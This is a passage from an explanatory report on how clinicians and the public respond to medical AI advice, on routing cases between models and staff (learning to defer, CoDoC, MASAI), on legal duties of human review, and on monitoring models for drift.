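Patients use these systems too. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images, and the model was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

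| Shown with the model's answer | Right advice | Wrong advice | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Confidence and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Confidence and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation written by a language model had the largest effect in both directions. By the formula above, advice with a written explanation would do more harm than good if the model's accuracy fell below about 61%, assuming people reacted the same way. The average also combines different kinds of mistake. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people an unnecessary appointment but does not find more cancers.

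Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without advice and about 33% with it. Advice alone seemed to raise accuracy more than advice with a written explanation (25.8 percentage points against 17.7), but the difference was not significant. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence of resilience.

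However, the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway, wrong advice cannot lower her accuracy, even if she drops her own diagnosis and copies the model's. A count of how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would be better evidence of how the advice affected them.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants, meaning people who were right only when the model was right, than among the physicians. This definition has the same weakness, because it includes people who rejected the wrong advice but gave a different wrong answer. The comparison fits the idea that expertise protects people from wrong advice, but doesn't establish how much.

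### Readable models and unusual cases

An interpretable model might be safer than a black box whose explanations people misread. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

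The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many bathrooms an apartment of that size would normally have. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

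Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it, but they failed to use that understanding when the model was wrong.

This doesn't undermine the case for having experts read a model before anyone uses it. The researchers found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, just as the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule. But they were looking for a weakness and had time to do so, unlike someone estimating one price after another or a doctor with a queue of patients.

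### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Doctors who know that language models make mistakes can still follow their incorrect advice. In a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians first completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). The physicians then worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received advice without errors, while the other group's advice contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted.

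NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group working without advice, so part of the gap could come from good advice helping the other group rather than from errors harming this one. Either way, physicians' scores still depended on the quality of the advice despite the training.

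People also ignore advice they should take. On ordinary apartments, participants in the price experiments did better with the model than without it, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a ratio called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1.2 million and settles on $900,000, they have moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 1 means adopting the model's estimate, and 0 means ignoring it. Showing people the simple formula did not significantly change the weight they gave to the model, and neither did telling them that the estimates came from a human expert.

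A flawed explanation can also make people reject a correct answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when the short output gave the right diagnosis, radiologists gave a different one 10% of the time if the explanation was correct and 19% of the time if it was not. The two figures come from different cases, so the explanation may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Deciding first

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. This forces them to look at the case, and it seemed to work in the third price experiment. Participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who did not. But this was a comparison with earlier experiments, which also differed in other ways. For example, they asked people to guess the model's answer.

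Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the advice, then had everyone reconsider. Final accuracy was nearly the same for both orders, among the public and among physicians. Seeing the advice first seemed to increase the share of deferential participants. Among the public, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share rose by 19 points.

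The researchers call this clear evidence for deciding first, which is too strong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a suggested workflow in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This design is sensible, but it could reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards.

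### Warnings, training and contrasting explanations

Warning people about a particular case has better support. In the fourth price experiment, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than participants who saw no message, and seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect. The researchers chose which apartments to flag, so there were no false alarms. A hospital's OOD detector would raise many false alarms, and staff might learn to ignore it.

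Showing the model's confidence is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. Every member of the public in the dermatology study saw a confidence figure, and wrong advice still did a lot of damage. Giving people more information about the model's reliability helped in a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of its answer to each case, based on the scores of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

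The trial tested the two aids together, so it does not show which one helped. The coloured rating also does more than display uncertainty, because it adds the outputs of three more models. It would not protect against an error that all the models share.

There is less evidence about training people on a model's known failures. The 20-hour course in Pakistan was general, and the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. The red message in the price experiment suggests a specific reminder at the right moment may be more useful than a general lesson weeks earlier. A hospital that knows its model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube could display that fact whenever the model clears such a patient.

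A contrasting explanation gives the reasons for one answer over another, such as why a shadow is more likely to be pneumonia than a tumour. It should encourage a doctor to consider the alternative. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology study was similar, giving reasons for and against each one, yet radiologists who saw it followed the leading diagnosis when it was wrong more often than other participants did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Comparing the model's answer with the doctor's own first answer might avoid that problem, but this would need testing.

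### From vignettes to practice

All the experiments on diagnosis described so far used written cases, stored images or simulated patients. The participants could not examine a real patient, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. In the radiology study, the average case description was 55 words long. Doctors might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful because they are tired and in a hurry.

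The share of errors in vignette studies is also unrealistic. Half of the model advice in Jabbour and colleagues' study came from biased models. In a clinic, a doctor may see fifty good answers before a bad one, which gives her more reason to trust the model and less practice catching its mistakes. Researchers can use vignettes to compare two ways of presenting advice, but not to estimate how often patients would be harmed.

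They are also too short to show whether people lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

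The study involved real patients and experienced doctors, but it was observational. Once the centres had the software, examinations were randomly assigned by date to use it or not, so doctors could not save it for particular patients. The study's weakness is that it compared two periods, and patients or workloads may have differed between them. It also had no comparison centres without the software. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences.

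Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, and a six-point drop is large enough to take seriously. A better study would introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and have doctors at all of them do some randomly chosen examinations without it. A hospital can also track its own staff's unaided results, starting before it installs a system.

### A test on a hospital's own staff

A hospital can run a small experiment with 24 clinicians and 24 past cases whose diagnoses are well established. It should choose 16 cases that the model got right in the silent trial and eight that it got wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a similar experiment with 22 physicians and 16 cases, in which the AI's list included the right diagnosis for half the cases. Including model errors in a third of the cases, rather than half, makes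 staff less likely to stop trusting the model halfway through.

Each clinician judges eight cases without the advice, eight with the advice, and eight with the advice and its explanation. The hospital rotates the versions so that eight clinicians see each case in each version. The screen should look the way it will in practice, and the advice should appear at the same point as it will in practice, either before or after the clinician answers. Someone who doesn't know which version a clinician saw should score the answers.

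Researchers should also ask clinicians what they would do next, because a changed decision about a scan or a discharge matters more to the patient than a small change in the clinician's confidence. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors looked at an X-ray, said whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and then said whether the AI's marking had changed their mind about ordering a CT scan.

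The results might look like these invented ones.

| Version | Correct when the model was right | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 83 of 128 (65%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Advice | 105 of 128 (82%) | 26 of 64 (41%) |
| Advice and explanation | 109 of 128 (85%) | 22 of 64 (34%) |

The advice clearly misled people, raising the share who gave the model's wrong answer by 31 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 45, if each answer counts as independent). The explanation appears to reduce that share by six points, but the interval runs from a 23-point reduction to a 10-point increase. The model was wrong in only eight of the test cases, and one especially convincing case could account for much of the result, so the hospital should look at each case separately.

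A hospital with these results should not count the explanation as a safeguard. It could instead try showing a warning on unusual cases, and repeat the test with new cases and clinicians who have not seen the original cases.

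## Dividing decisions between the model and people

If staff follow a model's wrong advice whether or not it comes with an explanation, a hospital can change who decides which cases. Suppose the model is right in 95% of familiar cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 60% of unfamiliar ones, while a clinician is right in 85% of both. The model's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. Together, the model and the clinician could do better than either alone, but that depends on how the hospital combines their decisions.

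### Four arrangements

When the model advises on every case, the clinician sees its answer and makes the final decision. She still has to read every case and work out for herself when the model is wrong.

An independent second reader judges each case without seeing the first reader's answer, and a third clinician settles disagreements. Suppose the model is the second reader, the question is yes or no, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the first clinician's. The two agree on the right answer in 74.8% of cases, disagree in 23.4% and make the same mistake in 1.8%. If the third clinician is right in 85% of the disagreements, overall accuracy is 94.7%. But disagreements tend to be hard cases, and if the third clinician is right in only 70% of them, overall accuracy is 91%. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this arrangement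 on retinal photographs. The arrangement needed far fewer human readings than using two human readers, with comparable diagnostic performance in some settings.

In triage by risk, the model's score determines how many people look at a case. In deferral, the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person. The table shows what each arrangement requires in the example.

| Arrangement | Clinician readings per 1,000 cases | When a model error slips through |
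|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | 1,000 | The clinician accepts the wrong advice |
| Independent second reader | 1,234 | The clinician makes the same mistake, or the third person sides with the model |
| Triage between one reader and two | 1,000 to 2,000 | A low score leaves the case with one reader, who misses the problem |
| Deferral | 200 with perfect routing | The model keeps the case |

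### Advice and the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Effects were measured with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

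The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment tested both situations with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so always following the AI would have been more accurate.

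Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving clinicians AI advice on every case becomes a worse choice as models overtake them on ordinary patients. A distribution shift can make the clinician better than the model again, though she may not realise it. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, so a hospital can't use these averages to predict what its own doctors will do.

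Radiologists have the same difficulty. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested professional radiologists on past chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes part of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without the AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists performed better when they had the clinical history, but the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

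Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of pneumonia, and a hazy patch multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the risk to 50%. If the AI then flags the image because of the same patch, the flag adds no information, but a radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, the best design sends most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help.

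Records from ordinary practice also show that doctors accept some kinds of AI advice more often than others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lung at one large hospital system. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported. Agreement rates don't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right, and the researchers are still estimating whether the AI improved care.

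### The deferral rule

Deferral takes the choice of whom to trust away from the clinician and gives it to a rule. For a case x, the rule is to send it to the person if

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < model's expected loss

Expected loss is the average harm from the mistakes the model or the clinician would make on cases like x. If all mistakes are equally bad and time doesn't matter, the rule reduces to choosing whichever is more likely to be right. Abstention depends only on the model's confidence, so it would withhold an answer with a 60% chance of being right even if the clinician's chance were 55%.

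The next table applies the rule to breast screening with invented figures. A missed cancer counts as a loss of 20 units, a needless recall as a loss of one, and a reading as a loss of 0.2. The human reader misses 20% of cancers and recalls 10% of healthy women, whatever the model's score. The model selects the option with the lower expected loss.

| Risk of cancer | Model's choice | Model's expected loss | Reader's expected loss, including time |
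|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Clear | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10% | Recall | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 60% | Recall | 0.40 | 2.64 |

Only the woman in the middle row should go to the reader. The calculation relies on calibrated risks, so if the model gives a 0.5% risk to a woman with an unfamiliar kind of tumour, the rule still leaves the decision to the model.

In the example at the start of this section, perfect routing sends every unfamiliar case to the clinician and leaves the rest to the model, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85%, or 93%. A real router makes mistakes. If it catches half the unfamiliar cases and wrongly sends 5% of the familiar ones, accuracy is 90.1%, still above the model's 88%, and the clinician sees 140 of every 1,000 cases. Wrongly sending a familiar case lowers accuracy only slightly here, because the clinician is nearly as good as the model on familiar cases. The router would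 have to wrongly send about 31% of them to erase the gain over the model alone.

The result depends more on the assumption that the clinician is right in 85% of unfamiliar cases. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If she is right in only 70% of the unfamiliar cases, the same router achieves 88.6% accuracy, hardly better than the model alone. Before installing a router, a hospital should therefore measure how well its staff do without the model's help on the cases the router would send them.

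### Learning the rule from past decisions

Training a router requires past cases that include the inputs, the right answer and the clinician's decision. The obvious method is to train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the clinician is right, then compare the two probabilities for each new case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how training a diagnostic model on all patients, including those a clinician can handle, can waste the model's capacity. In the paper's example, the model can separate two classes only with a straight line. The clinician classifies the larger group of patients perfectly, but no straight line can separate that group's classes. A model trained to fit both groups fits neither. If training left out the patients the clinician can handle, the model could learn the smaller group well.

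Their solution is to train the classifier and the router together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the loss to minimise is

−log p(right answer) − m × log p(defer)

where m is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if not, and the probabilities of all the answers, including "defer", add up to 1. When the clinician was wrong, the second term disappears and training rewards only the right diagnosis. When she was right, it rewards deferring as well.

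Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising the average of this loss gives the best rule if the model can take any form. Suppose that, for one kind of case, the leading diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right and the clinician has an 85% chance. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 38% (0.70/1.85) to the diagnosis and 46% (0.85/1.85) to deferral, so it defers. The guarantee is weaker when the type of model is limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that losses in this family can miss a combination that makes no mistakes, even when the chosen type of model allows one.

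Tests on small everyday photographs used simulated experts that knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the others. Joint training beat comparing two separate probabilities by about one percentage point on average, but by much more when data were scarce (70.1% against 62.3% with 2,000 training images). The scarce-data result is more relevant to hospitals, which usually have few cases with both a confirmed diagnosis and an unaided reading, though real clinicians' strengths are less clear-cut than those of the simulated experts.

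Dividing the work can also produce unfair results even when the person's decisions are fair. In another test, a classifier and a simulated expert identified hateful or offensive tweets, and the expert was equally accurate for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. False-alarm rates for the two groups differed by 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert, but by 45 for the whole system when the router compared separate probabilities. Joint training did not do significantly better. A hospital therefore has to measure each group's error rates for the combined system as well as for its parts.

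### CoDoC

Hospitals usually buy a finished model that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023) describes CoDoC, a router built for this situation. CoDoC uses only the model's score to decide whether to defer to clinicians. It estimates from past cases how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers in the range of scores where clinicians do better. Without the smoothing, many different ranges would fit a small set of cases equally well, which is another instance of the underspecification problem.

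CoDoC's main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each woman's images, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to this usual process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, with sensitivity at least as good. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial products, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the product alone. It did not help the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better router could have helped by letting one use up to ten separate ranges and train on the test cases. Even that router hardly improved on these two products alone, so the products' scores contained almost no information about when the radiologists would do better. A hospital can run the same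 check on its own records before it buys a router.

The British model was less accurate at an American screening centre, but after the researchers tuned CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers, using it to combine the model with the centre's radiologists outperformed either alone. Among British women over 70, for whom the model raised many more false alarms than the readers did, CoDoC deferred to the readers more often and recovered much of the lost performance, but did not outperform them.

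These were all simulations with past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings hypothetical. The radiologists had recorded their opinions during normal work, not while reading a queue of cases that a model had deferred. A router that uses only the score can't catch confident mistakes, so it doesn't replace the input gate. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the designers had divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

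### Triage by risk in breast screening

The evidence for triage is much stronger than the evidence for deferral. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

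*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group, at about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

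*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse by this measure, but it does not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

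This is a strong result from a randomised trial in an ordinary screening programme. It doesn't support letting software clear mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist looked at every image. The trial also tested triage and advice together, so it doesn't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks on the images.

The trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but for interval cancers, which screening had missed, it stayed at about 45%. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. An update also changes which women get a second reader, so a programme should recheck its cut-off after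 each one.

### When staff overrode a wrong score

Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides rare evidence of what people do when a real system goes wrong. In August 2016, the county gave its hotline workers a tool that uses administrative records to score each report of neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. Workers decide whether to investigate, but if the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

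A technical fault caused some inputs to be miscalculated, often as zeros, so the tool showed the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Later home visits support the workers' judgement. Of the families visited in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

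The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, their decisions followed the correct scores more closely, and the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. But 57% is still well above the overall investigation rate of about 45%, so the false label may have influenced some decisions. The mistaken cases may also have been riskier than average, and a retrospective study can't separate these two explanations.

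De-Arteaga and colleagues point to conditions that probably helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which still contained the information the tool had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A radiologist whose model misreads an unfamiliar disease has the image but no second record with the right answer. Staff hired after a tool arrives may also lack experience making decisions without it. The study shows that people can catch a model's mistakes if they have separate information and know how to use it, but it doesn't show that having a person in the loop makes a system safe.

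### Legal duties of human review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

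These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

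Under the American rules, by contrast, independent review is only a condition of the exemption described earlier, not a duty on hospitals. The FDA's current guidance is dated 29 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) records that it replaced a version issued on 6 January. According to CITI Program, software that analyses images or signals tends to count as a device, so the exemption matters mainly for software that works from records and text.

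According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA will no longer enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. The restriction on urgent decisions remains, but Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined which decisions are urgent. The developer of a sepsis alert can't be sure whether the restriction applies without asking the FDA.

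Both sets of rules assume that a suitably informed person can catch the model's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes matters worse because having a nominal reviewer lets agencies adopt flawed systems and blame the reviewer afterwards. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

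The experiments with biased models and flawed advice support Green's doubts about the average reviewer. The Allegheny study is a counterexample, but its workers had advantages that few rules guarantee. Green's demand for evidence is the part of his argument most useful to a hospital, which can meet it by running the staff experiment described earlier. A reviewer who corrects 10% of the model's errors in that test should not count as a safeguard, even if the arrangement satisfies the law.

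### Workload, authority and liability

Deferral creates the most work for clinicians when the model is performing worst. If unfamiliar cases rise from 20% to 40% in the running example, the router sends the clinician 230 cases per 1,000 instead of 140. Each case may also take her longer, because the router no longer sends her the easy ones. A department that planned for 140 will have a backlog, and managers may be tempted to clear it by raising the threshold for deferral. The hospital should plan for the higher number and decide in advance which other work can wait.

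Triage and second reading change the workload less suddenly, but they also need people, and a reviewer with a minute per case can't do much more than agree with the model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, in programmes already short of staff.

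Overrides that could do more harm if wrong should require more approval. Allegheny's workers needed approval to close a case that the tool had marked as mandatory, but not to investigate one with a low score. This makes sense if missing a case of abuse is worse than making an unnecessary visit, though an unnecessary investigation also harms a family. For a sepsis alert, a nurse might be free to call a doctor whatever the score, but need a second opinion to dismiss a very high one. Staff should record a short reason for each override so that someone can later check how often the overrides were right. If overrides correct 60 errors and introduce 45, they are adding very little, and the hospital should find out which kinds of case staff override correctly.

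Liability is simplest to assign when the same person sees the case, has time to assess it and is free to disagree with the model. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite situation, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A doctor who must approve 200 outputs an hour is in that position. When a model defers only some cases to clinicians, no clinician sees the rest, so the hospital must agree with the vendor beforehand on who is liable for them.

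The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. She will still need to show what went wrong, so the hospital should keep the model's version, its output, the router's decision and the name of whoever made the final choice.

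## Monitoring the system and falling back when it fails

A model that passes every test before launch can still get worse, because patients, equipment and treatments keep changing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews studies of how quickly this happens. In one, which used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, models that predict deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year, but gradually declined and needed retraining. In another, models for acute kidney injury kept ranking patients well for nine years, but their risk estimates became less accurate. Performance can also drop suddenly, as when a laboratory changes its units overnight. A hospital therefore has to watch several signals, and staff need to know what to do when one of them suggests a problem.

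### Signals, from fastest to most informative

Faults in the data supply show up within hours if someone counts the values that are missing, late, zero or out of range. In Allegheny County, a technical fault set some of the child-welfare tool's inputs to zero. A check on each input could easily have missed this, since zero is a normal value for many families, but a daily count might have shown a sudden rise in zeros.

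Changes in the inputs as a whole, such as older patients or a new scanner, take days or weeks to show, as do changes in the model's output. In the eight weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied had sepsis alerts for 9% or 10% of patients a day. The share was 11% in the week after the week of the first case, then 15% and 21% in the next two weeks. A chart with a limit of 12% would have given a warning in the second of these three weeks, perhaps a few days before the University of Michigan paused the alerts. The number of alerts was a weaker signal because the hospitals were emptying. It was 1,042 a day in that second week, not far above the 983 a day of one ordinary week.

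Staff overrides can reveal errors that automatic checks would miss, because staff see the patient. But a low override rate may mean either that the model is doing well or that staff have stopped checking it.

Only confirmed diagnoses and outcomes directly measure whether the model is right, but they arrive later than other monitoring signals. A hospital may wait days to confirm sepsis and years to learn that a scan showed an early cancer.

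Every added signal also adds false alarms. With 40 weekly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff would investigate an average of two false alarms a week. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit false alarms across all the checks together.

Language models need different checks because their output is text. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) mentions structured clinician review as one early strategy and says best practices are still taking shape. A hospital can also rerun its private test cases on a schedule. In a study that Guan and colleagues cite, GPT-4 changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. Some changes may reflect ordinary variation between sessions, so reruns need the same control as the original tests.

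### A test for changed inputs

A hospital can use a classifier two-sample test to check whether this month's X-rays differ from those in its silent trial. Staff take 1,000 images from each period and use half of them to train a small classifier to tell the periods apart. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right for about half of the remaining 1,000 images. It would score above 52.6% by chance only about one time in 20, so a higher score is evidence of a shift.

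The classifier would also score 100% if each image had its date printed in a corner, so staff must remove such marks first. With tens of thousands of images, the test can detect differences far too small to affect patients.

Even a large shift in the data may not harm a model's performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a published model that compares small images of tissue with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which used different scanners. A simple classifier could easily tell either hospital's images from the reference images.

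| Compared with the reference hospitals | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift (Mahalanobis distance), as a multiple of ordinary variation | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in the model's AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The model did slightly better at the hospital with the larger shift and much worse at the other. A shift score measures how different the images look, including differences in colour or sharpness that may not affect the diagnosis.

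The confidence index in the last row can be calculated without diagnoses. It is twice the average distance between the model's probability and 50%, so probabilities of 80% and 20% both count as 0.6, and 53% counts as 0.06. Guan and Zhou propose it as a more direct warning of worse performance. It moved in the right direction at both hospitals, but that would happen by chance one time in four, and the 20 batches from a hospital are not 20 independent tests. The researchers also kept the share of tumours at half in every batch. In a clinic, a change in how common tumours are could move the index without any change in the model's accuracy.

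Performance can also fall when the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, which is called concept shift. Suppose a model flags every patient with a blood marker above 50, the same threshold doctors use to diagnose the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 80 are above 50 and another 40 are between 40 and 50. If a new guideline lowers the diagnostic threshold to 40, the model catches 80 of the 120 ill patients, or 67%, instead of all of them. The blood results have not changed, so no test of the inputs can detect the problem.

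### How long it takes to notice missed cases

Suppose a model catches 85% of ill patients when it is introduced, and a fault lowers this to 75%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed ill patients it needs is

n = (1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 91

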